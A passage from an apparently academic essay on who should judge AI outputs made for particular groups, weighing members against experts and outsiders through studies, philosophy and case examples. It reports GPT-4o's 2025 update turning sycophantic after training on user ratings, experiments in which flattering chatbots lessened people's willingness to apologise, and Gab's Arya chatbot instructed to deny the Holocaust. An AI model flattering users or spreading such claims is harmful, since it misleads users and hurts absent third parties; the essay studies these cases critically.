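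A separate group of 153 primary care doctors, working on harder cases, kept most of the benefit of the AI's advice and were much less likely to be misled by explanations of its errors. Medical students deferred more to wrong advice on the same cases, so the different task alone doesn't explain the doctors' results. But both doctors and lay people did worse on cases the AI got wrong if they saw its verdict before forming an opinion. An expert who reads a fluent defence of an output before rating it could be influenced in the same way.

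### An update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), automated tests had looked good before the release, and a small number of users who had tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

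Users' approval had also helped shape the model, because the update added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The company says, plausibly, that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but ratings can become less informative once a model is trained to optimize them.

Answers that please users may tend to be more useful, but training a model to please can produce answers that please for some other reason. Experiments have found, for example, that people rate flattering advice highly. A similar problem arose in medicine in the 1980s, when doctors gave many heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die. A large trial then found that two of the drugs suppressed the heartbeats but increased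 deaths.

The episode is weaker evidence for relying on experts than it may seem. The testers were OpenAI's own staff, they had not identified flattery as the problem, and the company does not report how often similar doubts proved unfounded. Feedback from the much larger public that received the update also helped reveal the fault within days. A post on the company's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes OpenAI's earlier admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Users' approval might have been a better guide if OpenAI had waited longer and asked more people.

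### Adaptive preferences

Waiting longer would not help if people had learned to be content with too little. The philosopher Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox sincerely stops wanting them, but only because he can't have them, and he doesn't notice that this is why. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might. He concludes that if people's wants depend on what was available, how well those wants are satisfied is a poor measure of how well off people are.

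Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty and sex discrimination. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes severely malnourished women in an Indian village without reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to discuss it. A satisfaction survey before the programme would have been misleading. Nussbaum proposes judging people's situations by a list of capabilities that everyone should have, including good health and control over one's surroundings, but she leaves people free not to use them.

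Serene Khader worries that outsiders see adaptive preferences where there are none. A woman who lets her husband eat first may believe that she deserves less food, or she may be avoiding conflict with him because he controls the household's money. In the second case, she has accepted a bad arrangement but would take a better one. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Khader counts a preference as adaptive only if it is incompatible with basic flourishing, it formed under bad conditions, and the person would probably give it up under better ones. She also thinks that outsiders should identify such preferences by talking to the person, and that having one does not mean someone is generally unable to decide for herself.

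The interviews suggest that the autistic workers' enthusiasm for GPT-4 was not an adaptive preference, though it may look like one because many had so little other support. People with adaptive preferences stop wanting what they can't get, but these participants complained about supervisors who brushed them off and personnel departments that refused to help, and clearly still wanted better treatment.

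Approval of advice to stay at home is harder to interpret. One autistic person may like the advice because parties exhaust her. Another may give it the same rating because she lost interest in company after years of being unwelcome. Following Khader's third condition, an organizer could test this by inviting both to small, quiet gatherings with people who understand autism. If someone who had said she had no interest in company came to enjoy them and wanted more, her earlier preference was probably adaptive. If she still preferred to stay at home, there would be much less reason to think so.

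Experts' standards can also be adaptive. A coach who has spent twenty years preparing clients for intolerant workplaces may have stopped imagining tolerant ones. She might then treat conformity as good for her clients in itself, when they only needed it to keep a job.

### The charge of paternalism

Paternalism is interfering with someone's choices, without her consent, for her own good. A job coach who rates an answer poorly doesn't interfere with anyone's choices, but the company might if it responds by removing the advice from every answer or making the model refuse to discuss the subject. The charge of paternalism therefore applies more to how companies use experts' ratings than to the ratings themselves.

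Mill allowed that someone may stop a man from stepping onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Correcting a wrong answer about a mole is similar, because the user wants to know whether she has cancer and the correction helps her find out. Discouraging an autistic user from going on a date is different if she already understands the risks and wants to go. If there is a risk she hasn't considered, adding a warning about it would respect her choice better than steering her away from the date.

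Panels of members can be paternalistic too. Cautious autistic raters could train a model to keep more adventurous autistic people at home.

The idea of adaptive preferences makes paternalism easier to justify, because anyone who dislikes a group's verdict can say that its members have learned to put up with something bad. Many disabled people say that their lives go well, and others often dismiss this as adaptation. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects that this dismissal assumes that being disabled is bad for a person, when it is supposed to show it. An evaluator who sets aside autistic workers' approval on these grounds should at least be able to name a better option that the workers would choose if they had it, and say what evidence would change the evaluator's mind.

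### What outcome studies could settle

Some disagreements between members and experts are about what will happen, and others are about what matters. Many involve both, so it helps to break them into smaller questions:

| Question | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| Is this mole a melanoma? | A biopsy |
| How often do autistic workers lose their jobs after telling a manager? | Following workers who tell and comparable workers who do not |
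| Does advice to decline invitations prevent burnout? | A randomized trial lasting several months |
| Is a calmer life worth being lonelier? | No outcome study |

Few studies have measured such outcomes over time. Wang, RW and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, reviewed 286 studies available by July 2025. In 85 of them, people only acted as raters or provided material for comparison, and another 52 involved no people. The reviewers found that most of the evidence came from assessments of chatbots' answers and people's reports of their own views or use. They identified long-term studies and higher-stakes situations as important gaps.

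A trial of workplace advice could randomly assign autistic workers to an ordinary chatbot, a version that job coaches had revised, or no chatbot. Researchers would follow them for a year and record whether they kept their jobs, whether employers granted their requests for accommodations, and how exhausted and lonely they were. Autistic workers would help choose these measures, since a trial that counted only job retention would favour the coaches' priorities.

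The trial could also compare the judges. Before it began, autistic raters and coaches would each predict which version would do better on each measure, and participants would rate the advice when they received it. If participants' early ratings predicted who was less exhausted a year later, companies would have some reason to use such ratings instead of waiting. Before relying on them to choose between versions, researchers would also need to find, over several trials, that the higher-rated version usually had better outcomes. The same test would show whether people are right to trust coaches' experience.

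Large effects would be fairly easy to detect. If 80 per cent of one group and 90 per cent of another kept their jobs, researchers would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1) / 0.1² ≈ 196

workers in each group for an 80 per cent chance of finding the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Testing a single tip is much harder because most people will not act on it. Suppose that advice to disclose autism persuades an extra 10 per cent of workers to do so, and that disclosure lowers their chance of keeping their jobs by 20 percentage points. The difference between the two groups as a whole would be only two points. If 90 per cent of the group without the tip kept their jobs, the trial would need about 3,800 workers in each group.

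Researchers could instead follow workers who disclose and workers who do not, which would be cheaper but give results that are harder to interpret. People with sympathetic managers may be more likely to disclose, which would make disclosure look safer than it is. Others may disclose only when they are already in trouble, which would make it look riskier than it is. Recording the manager's attitude and the worker's situation beforehand would reduce both problems but probably not remove them.

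Suppose a good trial found that cautious advice reduced burnout but increased loneliness. Each worker would still have to decide for herself whether the trade-off was worthwhile. Wohn and colleagues suggest letting users adjust how far a model favours comfort over opportunity. The main drawback, which they note, is that someone asking for help may not know what kind she needs.

A worker's choice would be better informed if she had tried both kinds of advice. Mill thought the best judges of two pleasures are people who have known both. Researchers could apply this idea by giving each worker cautious advice for three months and bolder advice for another three, in random order, and then asking which she wanted to keep. Her answer could still reflect habits or fears from before the study, and six months may be too short to make a friend or recover from burnout. But her answer would be much better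 evidence about her interests than a rating she gave a few minutes after reading a list of tips.

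## When an output that pleases a group puts others at risk

An autistic worker who follows cautious advice bears most of the consequences herself. The costs of other outputs fall on people who have no seat on the panel. One example is the congregation whose AI-written recruitment leaflet repeats a false rumour about its neighbours. Suppose the leaflet is worth 2 units to each of the congregation's 200 members and costs each of the 50 people in the neighbouring congregation 20 units. The members gain 400 units and the neighbours lose 1,000. Members who know all this will still approve the leaflet if they give a neighbour's loss a weight w, compared with their own gain, such that

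400 − 1,000w > 0,

which is true whenever w is below 0.4. They need not be malicious, since many people care much more about their own community than about the one down the road.

Better information can't correct the members' verdict, because they haven't made a mistake. If the company asks them whether the leaflet serves their congregation well, the right answer is yes, and a larger panel would give the same answer more confidently. Adding up everyone's gains and losses doesn't settle everything either. If the congregation had 1,000 members, their gains would exceed the neighbours' losses, but the rumour would still be false and the neighbours would still have reason to complain.

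The company could instead ask members whether the leaflet is acceptable when they consider everyone it affects. That would help only if members notice the effects on other people and give them enough weight.

### Advice that takes one side of a quarrel

The best experimental evidence concerns people who consult a chatbot about a quarrel, where bad advice may harm the other person. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied sycophantic advice, which flatters users or agrees with them too readily, in two experiments with 1,604 people in the United States. In one, participants imagined themselves in a conflict in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an AI's reply that either endorsed or criticized their conduct. In the other, participants discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot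 that either endorsed or criticized what they had done.

The version that *Science* published in March 2026 adds a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 people. It repeated the imagined conflicts but told some participants that a human had written the reply. The table compares people who received flattering advice with those who received critical advice:

| | Imagined conflict | Imagined conflict, human or AI adviser | Real conflict |
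|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |
| Rating of the advice's quality | +9% | +15% | +9% |

Participants also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to return to it. A company that trained a model on their ratings would probably make it more flattering, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50 per cent of those who had read flattering advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of those who had read criticism.

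The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view, which makes harm to that person hard for a rater to spot. Some participants described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair".

These figures compare approval with criticism, so they don't show how flattery compares with no advice. Critical replies may have made people more willing to apologize, which would explain some of the gap. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as tacit approval. In the experiment with real conflicts, nobody had established who was in the wrong, so some participants may have been right not to apologize. Willingness to apologize also fell only modestly in that experiment, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The researchers didn't track the other people in these conflicts to see whether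 they were worse off.

Cheng and colleagues' participants were advised as individuals, and the advice was not tailored to an identity group. But the mechanism requires only a user who enjoys support and an absent other party, and groups also have disputes with outsiders. A congregation might ask a chatbot how to answer its neighbours' complaint about parking. If the reply assures members that they have done nothing wrong, they may like it for the same reason the participants liked theirs.

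A group might be harder to flatter than an individual, because some members may have friends on the other side, or easier, because members can encourage one another's sense of grievance. Researchers could test this by recruiting cyclists and drivers who share a dangerous road, giving each side either flattering or balanced advice about the dispute, and recording what compromise each would accept after discussing it. Each side should also rate the other's advice, since it is in a good position to notice what that advice leaves out.

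### Partisans and chatbots that agree with them

Supporters of a political party are more like the groups companies tailor products for, and they tend to prefer agreement to opposition. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* describes three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. Participants consistently chose chatbots that agreed with them over ones that challenged them. They considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people more extreme and more certain in their views, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect.

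People became more extreme because the facts they were shown were one-sided, whereas their enjoyment came from being validated. If so, a developer may not have to choose between pleasing partisans and informing them. A chatbot could treat someone's concern about immigration as reasonable and still give her the figures the other side would cite.

People may also like balance as much as agreement. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports a small experiment in which average trust was 5.49 for a balanced chatbot, 5.17 for one that agreed with the participant and 4.56 for one that disagreed. Only the chatbot that disagreed was trusted significantly less than the others.

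A much larger study, in which 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations of political answers, found a similar pattern. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay by one of the researchers, adds that partisans rated answers slanted towards their own side higher than other people did. But Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest ratings to answers without a slant.

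This result is encouraging but hard to interpret, since an answer that agrees with someone may not look slanted to them. Participants in the sycophancy experiments, for example, thought agreeable chatbots were unbiased. But Democrats said that models favour Democratic views, which suggests that people can sometimes recognize a bias in their own favour.

Which chatbot partisans choose may matter less than how accurate it is. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) had 705 Americans check political headlines with a left-leaning or right-leaning chatbot. Among participants who could choose, 89 per cent of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64 per cent of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. Yet both chatbots changed users' trust in headlines, largely regardless of whether the chatbot matched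 their politics.

Even when the chatbots were wrong, they changed people's minds. When one called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by about one point on a five-point scale. This was fairly rare because He and colleagues had told both chatbots to consult established fact-checking sites where possible, an instruction that a political movement can leave out when it builds its own chatbot.

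None of these experiments measured harm to people outside the partisan groups. Becoming more extreme does not in itself harm anyone, and in 1850 many Americans considered the immediate abolition of slavery extreme. But the experiments do show that members' approval is poor evidence that an output treats their opponents fairly, since people may approve of a one-sided account without noticing that it is one-sided.

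### Chatbots built for extremists

Gab, a far-right social network, has built chatbots for its own users. Gilbert, in *Gab’s Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust*, reported that it launched almost 100, including a version of Adolf Hitler. Gab instructed its default chatbot, Arya, to believe that "the Holocaust narrative is exaggerated" and to oppose vaccines.

In *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) tested Arya and nine other chatbots with a series of messages expressing antisemitism, misogyny or hatred of migrants. They classified 162 of Arya's 180 responses as high-risk, compared with about one in 30 responses from mainstream systems. Among all the higher-risk responses, the most common problem was endorsing a conspiracy theory, rather than directly inciting violence.

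The researchers wrote the test messages themselves, so the test measures what Arya will say, not what Gab's users think of it or do afterwards. A panel of those users would probably approve, partly because people who reject Gab's prevailing outlook are likely to leave or never join. When shared beliefs define a group, its members will almost certainly approve of an output that repeats those beliefs, so an evaluator learns very little from their approval. An evaluator can learn more from Deaf people's opinions of an animated signer, because those who dislike it are still part of the group.

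Small Wars Journal's *FuehrerLLM* (2026) describes an even starker case, an early-stage AI project of the same name to promote Nazi ideology. Committed Nazis might be excellent judges of whether its output expresses Nazism well, but their approval would be a reason not to release it.

People who believe in members' right to decide can accept this conclusion, because that right covers only matters that mainly concern the group. But someone has to determine which matters those are. A Gab user might say that his conversations with Arya are his own business. That is hard to argue about Arya's public replies on X. Blue Square Alliance, which campaigns against antisemitism, puts their number in the tens of thousands in *Gab AI* and says they amplify antisemitic stories. Jewish users of X may see these replies without ever having chosen to talk to Arya.

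Private conversations can affect other people if they change what the user does. *You Talkin' to Me?* (Allen, 2025) describes a warning by Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism legislation for the British government, that extremists could build chatbots to draw people into their beliefs. Such a chatbot could endanger others even if very few of its users became violent. If one user in 10,000 attacked somebody because of it, the other 9,999 could still give it honest and favourable ratings.

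### Judging on other people's behalf

Asking raters about other people is an obvious way to bring outsiders' interests into the evaluation. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues did this for DIVE, a dataset of ratings of AI-generated images, which they describe in *Whose View of Safety?* (2025). They had 637 people rate 1,000 images, made from prompts that testers had designed to produce harmful content. The raters said how harmful they found each image themselves and how harmful they thought others would find it. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, used the same ratings to calculate these averages, on a scale from 0 to 4:

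| Raters | How harmful they found the images | How harmful they thought others would find them |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Latinx | 0.81 | 1.20 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |

Every group expected others to find the images more harmful than its own members did. The personal ratings of the five ethnic groups average 0.87, while their estimates for others average 1.17, about a third higher. If "others" means people like the rest of the raters, those estimates were too high. Communication researchers have known since the 1980s that people tend to think the media affect others more than themselves, and something similar may have happened here.

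But the White raters' estimate for others, 1.04, was slightly below the Black raters' rating for themselves, 1.09. So a rater can overestimate how sensitive the public is and still underestimate the harm reported by the people who find the images most harmful.

Groups differed less when they were judging for others. The probability that a Black rater would give an image a higher score than a White rater fell from 57 to 53 per cent. Individual raters also agreed more when judging for others (0.658 on one measure of agreement, against 0.568 for their personal ratings), although Wang and colleagues describe the personal ratings as more consistent. Perhaps people of all backgrounds were imagining the same vague public, since nobody had told them who the others were.

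This suggests that group members may be able to set aside some of their own reactions when a question asks them to. But agreement about an imaginary public is of little use to a particular person at risk. An evaluator of the congregation's leaflet should ask about the neighbouring congregation by name and check the answers with some of its members.

The question should cover effects as well as reactions. Raters in DIVE predicted how harmful others would find an image, which works for images that shock or insult the people who see them. But the rumour could deter people from joining the neighbouring congregation even if nobody there ever read the leaflet and reacted to it.

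External evaluators are not automatically better at judging on behalf of others. People trained in safety policy had already rated the same images, and they missed many bias problems that the more varied pool of raters reported. Evaluators who are independent of a system's maker have less reason to overlook a third party, but they may not know what that person's life is like.

### Members at risk from their own group

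An output can also put some members of a group at risk while pleasing the rest. *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), by the political philosopher Will Kymlicka, offers a way to think about such cases by distinguishing external protections from internal restrictions. A minority uses external protections against the larger society, for example to stop outsiders from buying up its land or closing schools that teach in its language. It uses internal restrictions against its own members, such as punishing those who abandon its religion.

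Kymlicka thinks liberals should support external protections that make groups more equal, but reject internal restrictions on members' basic freedoms. He does not approve of every external protection. Under apartheid in South Africa, for example, a White minority claimed most of the country's land, which made the groups much less equal.

The distinction is useful to a company building an assistant for a strict religious community. Members might ask that the assistant describe their festivals accurately to outsiders and refuse to write mock scripture. They might also ask that it tell young members nothing about divorce law or how to find a job elsewhere. A panel of devout members could support all these requests in good faith. On Kymlicka's view, the company has good reason to agree to the requests that protect the community from ridicule and to refuse those that keep members from learning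 about their other options.

Some features help a group but disadvantage some of its members. An assistant that replies only in a minority language may help the language survive, but it also shuts out members who read the majority language more easily. The company then has to ask how much the restriction harms those members and whether they can easily use something else.

Susan Okin, another political philosopher, asks what should happen when a minority's customs conflict with women's equality. In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997), she gives the example of France, which in the 1980s quietly allowed immigrant men to bring several wives into the country. Some of the wives later told reporters that polygamy had been barely tolerable in their countries of origin and was unbearable in France. An official who consulted only the husbands would have thought the policy respected the group's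 wishes.

Okin also argued that Kymlicka's test misses much of what holds women back, because it happens at home without a formal rule. AI-written guidance on marriage might accept that a wife may legally keep her wages but still advise her to hand them over. The guidance contains no formal restriction, and the husbands on a panel may find it wise.

Adding women to the panel might not be enough. Okin thought older women often have a stake in enforcing customs that once constrained them, so she wanted young women in particular to take part in decisions about a group's rights. A company could follow her advice by collecting young women's ratings in private and reporting them separately. If 10 per cent of a panel are young women and all of them object, a report of 90 per cent approval would hide the most important result.

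Several respondents to Okin's essay, including the legal scholar Azizah al-Hibri, objected that she judged minority cultures from outside and gave too little attention to women who defend them. A young woman may want religious guidance on marriage because she believes in it. An evaluator who assumes she must be a victim disregards her view, as a panel of husbands might.

### Telling a real risk from disapproval

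Majorities have often presented their dislike of a minority as concern for safety. In 1977 the singer Anita Bryant led a campaign called Save Our Children against a law in Dade County, Florida, that protected gay people from discrimination. Voters repealed the law by more than two to one. If those voters had evaluated an AI assistant that helped gay teenagers find a support group, many would presumably have failed it as a danger to children.

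Well-meaning outsiders can have a similar effect. In the image study by Wang and colleagues, one image was generated from a prompt that contained the n-word. All the Black raters called the image safe, and all the other raters called it unsafe. A company that followed the majority would have removed it, perhaps believing that this protected Black people. This was only one image, and probably only about six of its raters were Black, but amplified harm was also common in *ModelCitizens*.

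Counting objections puts small groups at a further disadvantage. If a group has 5,000 members in a city of a million, and 1 per cent of the other residents dislike an output made for it, the objectors outnumber the group by nearly two to one. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about what one has or does oneself, from external preferences, about what other people have or do. He argued that counting external preferences can deny people equal treatment, since some people then lose out merely because others think less of them.

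Following Dworkin's distinction, evaluators could ask whether the output would make the objector worse off even if she never found out about it. The neighbouring congregation would lose potential members even if it never saw the leaflet. The person whose friend follows flattering advice would go without an apology whether or not she knew a chatbot was involved. But a voter who disapproves of a gay teenager's support group loses nothing if he doesn't hear of it.

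The question misses some real risks. Hearing threats or racist abuse is itself harmful, so Arya's public replies to strangers can do harm that a private joke among friends does not. In such cases, evaluators should consider whether the output targets particular people and whether those people can reasonably avoid it. Someone who seeks out a group's private conversation in order to be offended by it has a weaker complaint than someone who receives abuse in reply to a post.

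Evaluators can also check their own consistency by swapping the groups. They could take a minority congregation's leaflet, write a version for the largest church in town with the same tone and claims about its neighbours, and have different evaluators judge each version. If 40 per cent of evaluators fail the minority's leaflet and 15 per cent fail the church's, at least some of the objections are probably to the minority rather than its leaflet. The comparison is less informative if the same words would have different effects, as when a large and powerful church spreads a rumour about a small one.

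Anyone who claims that an output is dangerous should say who it would harm, how, and what evidence would show this. Bryant's campaign made the false empirical claim that gay teachers endangered children. The claim that flattering advice makes people less likely to apologize is also empirical, and an experiment supports it. A risk doesn't have to be certain to count, but the less likely or serious it is, the less it justifies taking from the group.

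Vaccination is a harder case, because both the group's distrust and the danger to others may be real. Imagine a chatbot for parents who distrust medical authorities, perhaps because doctors mistreated their community in the past. It tells them that they can safely skip the measles vaccine, and they rate it highly. One person with measles can infect about 15 others if nobody is immune, so each case leads on average to fewer than one new case only when the immune share of the population is above

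1 − 1/15 ≈ 93 per cent.

Below that level outbreaks can keep growing, and they can reach babies who are too young for the vaccine.

Knowing all this might not change the parents' verdict. If nearly everyone else vaccinates, a fully informed parent may correctly judge that her own child is unlikely to catch measles, and leave other people to maintain the protection. The danger to babies does not depend on anyone's opinion of her community, and the same objection would apply if the parents belonged to the majority. An evaluator therefore has good reason to use a veto or a minimum standard to require that the chatbot give accurate information about measles, including the risk to other people's children. This does not justify making the chatbot praise doctors or stopping it from discussing how they treated the community.

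## Procedures that divide the judgement

Supporters of a fourth position think that "Does this output serve the group well?" combines several questions, and that each should go to whoever is best placed to answer it. For the measles chatbot, physicians could decide whether its statements about the vaccine are true, parents whether it describes their community's history with doctors fairly, and an external evaluator whether it endangers other people's babies.

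### Mansbridge's "contingent yes"

The most developed theory behind this position is about parliaments. Mansbridge (1999), in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, asked when disadvantaged groups gain from having representatives who share their background, which political scientists call descriptive representation. She answered with a "contingent yes" and named four conditions that favour it:

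- Members distrust the dominant group, and so communicate badly with representatives who belong to it.
- The group's interests are "uncrystallized", meaning that an issue is too new for parties and candidates to have taken positions on it.
- People have long treated the group as unfit to rule, and seeing members in office helps to change that.
- Past discrimination has made the government less legitimate in members' eyes.

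Having members in office improves decisions when there is distrust or the issue is new. When the problem is a history of exclusion or a lack of legitimacy, their presence does some good even if the decisions stay the same.

Mansbridge's example of a new issue is a 1993 Senate amendment, attached to an unrelated bill, to renew a design patent for the United Daughters of the Confederacy. The design included the Confederate flag. Carol Moseley-Braun, the only Black senator, noticed the amendment, objected and persuaded enough colleagues to change their votes. Her voters could not have instructed her beforehand, because nobody had raised the matter in her campaign. AI outputs pose the same problem, since researchers cannot survey autistic workers about a tip that no chatbot has yet given.

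Mansbridge also distinguishes deliberation, in which representatives work out what to do, from aggregation, in which they count votes. A committee on the design of surgical instruments should hear from left-handed people. But when left-handers already know what they want and the legislature only has to vote, a right-handed representative who fears losing the next election can represent them well enough. By analogy, members matter most in writing criteria and discussing doubtful cases, and less in applying a clear criterion to a large number of answers.

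The analogy is weaker on the second point because members cannot remove a rater the way voters can remove a representative. Outsiders who apply members' criteria therefore need some other check, such as having members rescore a random sample of the outsiders' ratings.

In theory, one member is enough to bring an idea into a discussion. Mansbridge thinks disadvantaged groups usually need more, because members develop ideas together, find it easier to voice an unpopular view when they are not alone, and disagree among themselves. She also says that descriptive representation can encourage essentialism, the belief that all members of a group share one nature, and can make voters less vigilant because they assume that someone like them must be on their side. Autistic users might likewise stop looking for faults in a product once they hear that autistic people evaluated it.

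### A third rater who reads the reasons

One way to divide the judgement is to bring in a third judge only when the first two disagree. Weidinger and colleagues, who found that members reported more broken rules than outsiders, used this procedure on their chatbot conversations. Two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely not broken" to "definitely broken", and wrote down their reasons. If their ratings were at least two points apart, an arbitrator read the conversation and both sets of reasons, then gave a third rating with an explanation.

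The criteria came from the company's content policy. Arbitrators normally had the same kind of expertise or group membership as the raters. The researchers kept the arbitrator's rating alongside the two earlier ones.

Arbitrators usually weighed both raters' arguments instead of simply siding with one. They often identified what the dispute was about, such as whether a fictional story with hateful content counts as promoting hate. Some raters had also read the instructions differently, for example by blaming the user when a chatbot broke a rule only after being tricked. A company that learns this can rewrite the rule, but a vote alone would have left it ambiguous.

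The evidence for arbitration is thin, because the researchers read a sample of the explanations but did not test whether arbitrated verdicts were better than majority votes. Two raters can also reach opposite verdicts without triggering arbitration, because "probably broken" and "probably not broken" are only one point apart. Nor is arbitration triggered when both raters make the same mistake.

Weidinger and colleagues used the procedure mostly for disputes among members or among physicians, not between the two groups. A company could adapt it by giving the arbitrator one member's reasons and one physician's. To test whether the reasons help, it could show half the arbitrators only the ratings, then see which half's decisions came closer to the verdict of a large new panel.

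### Rubrics written with community members

Members can also set the criteria and leave the scoring to others. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, tried this with 10 blind or partially sighted people in the United Kingdom and 17 people from the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu. Each community considered two objects. The blind or partially sighted participants considered the guide cane, which helps its user detect obstacles, and the braille notetaker, an electronic device for writing and reading notes in braille.

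In hour-long online workshops, participants looked at AI-generated images and real photographs of an object, or listened to descriptions of the pictures, and said whether each picture could represent the object to the public. They then listed what a good picture must show. From these answers the researchers wrote a rubric of yes-or-no criteria for each object, and an image had to meet all of them. A guide cane, for instance, had to be a stick about five feet long with white sections and a tip, and could not look like a wooden walking stick or a candy cane.

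The notetaker example shows that members contribute more than knowledge. Some notetakers have a braille keyboard and others a QWERTY one, so a picture of either can be accurate. The blind participants consistently preferred the braille keyboard, which emphasizes touch and fits their campaign for more public investment in accessible technology. An engineer could confirm that both kinds exist, but that would not settle which one blind people want the public to see.

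For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote rubrics for the six objects. Its rubric for the notetaker required a display for visual feedback, which is useless to a blind person. For the Kasavu saree, a white and gold garment from Kerala, its rubric largely matched the members'.

The researchers decided what went into the members' rubrics and left out points on which participants disagreed. One was whether a cane with red reflective tape was acceptable. In Britain, red bands on a white cane usually mean the user is deaf as well as blind. This omission may therefore matter most to deafblind people, because a scorer could mistake their canes for the forbidden candy-cane pattern. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that dropping contested criteria risks reproducing the dominant view.

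To test the rubrics, a researcher from the team scored 50 new images of each object. The pass rate was 40 per cent for guide canes, 8 per cent for notetakers and zero for Kerala's snake boats. GPT-4o then applied the same rubrics and agreed with the researcher on 78 to 88 per cent of images, depending on the object.

Those figures are less impressive than they sound, because most of the images were bad. A judge that failed every notetaker image would have agreed with the researcher 92 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for GPT-4o. GPT-4o clearly beat this rule only for guide canes. Of the notetaker images GPT-4o passed, the researcher thought only about one in four met the rubric.

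GPT-4o applied some criteria much better than others. It agreed with the researcher 98 per cent of the time on whether a cane was white, but only 39 per cent of the time on whether the braille was valid. Many of the criteria it applied badly were highly important to members. A company could reasonably let a model check the colours and ask people to check the braille.

### Experts before the answers, users after

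Szymanski and colleagues divide the work by time as well as by judge. When experts and lay users in nutrition and mathematics teaching wrote criteria for their study, five language models did the same task. The models' criteria, like people's, drifted towards whatever the AI answers happened to contain. The researchers therefore recommend this order:

1. Experts read the task and write criteria before seeing any answers. One dietitian, for example, required recommended cereals to have less than 20 per cent of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10 per cent for fibre.
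2. A language model, also working only from the task, adds routine checks and helps people turn vague remarks into criteria that others can apply.
3. Lay users read the answers during ordinary usability testing and write criteria about clarity, layout and tone.
4. If the budget allows, experts return to look slowly for errors and omissions, instead of giving quick scores.

People or models can then score answers against the combined list. Some criteria conflicted, and the recommendations do not settle who decides in those cases. One teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step of a problem, while a model's criterion called for a breakdown of the steps that followed. A dietitian banned the term "glycemic index" from an answer that, under a model's criterion, should have explained it.

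Few people would side with the model in these cases, but conflicts between experts and users are harder to resolve. Before seeing any answers, dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria that called for follow-up questions, while lay users in nutrition wrote none. The dietitians may be right that good advice depends on a person's history. But many of the autistic workers who tried the two advisers found such questions off-putting, and users who give up halfway get no advice.

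The timing of the third step is also debatable. Szymanski and colleagues think it matters less if answers influence lay users, since their role is to react to what they see. Yet before seeing any answers, lay users in nutrition wrote an average of 1.8 criteria about visual formatting, while the dietitians wrote none. Mansbridge's argument about new issues also supports involving members from the start, at least when designers know little about the group. Members who are brought in only after an answer is finished may comment on its tone and never mention what it left out.

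Szymanski and colleagues have not tested the sequence in practice or shown that criteria from all three sources lead to more reliable scores than an ordinary rubric.

### Local readers and the scientists who check the facts

Different judges can also assess different aspects of an output. O Connell, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Plain Language Summarization of Environmental Health Research Using Generative AI*, held workshops in Louisville, Kentucky, with 97 people, 81 of them from a youth mentoring programme and the rest from an environmental advisory board and a faith-based group. The participants judged the form and relevance of GPT-4o's summaries of three environmental health papers. The researchers, who had written the papers, checked the summaries for accuracy.

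Members of the advisory board thought a 600-word summary in continuous prose was too much like a research paper. Young people found 300 words of bullet points easier to read but sometimes too simple. The version with headings and definitions was the most popular. Participants generally wanted 300 to 400 words, definitions before findings and an explanation of why the research mattered to communities like theirs. Adults also wanted the summaries to mention that pollution often affects disadvantaged neighbourhoods most. The researchers then wrote a new prompt with these requirements.

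The researchers did not systematically test the new prompt with participants or measure whether anyone understood the summaries, for instance with a short quiz. The comparison between formats is also loose, because the main feedback on the long version came from the advisory board, while that on the bullet points came from the young people.

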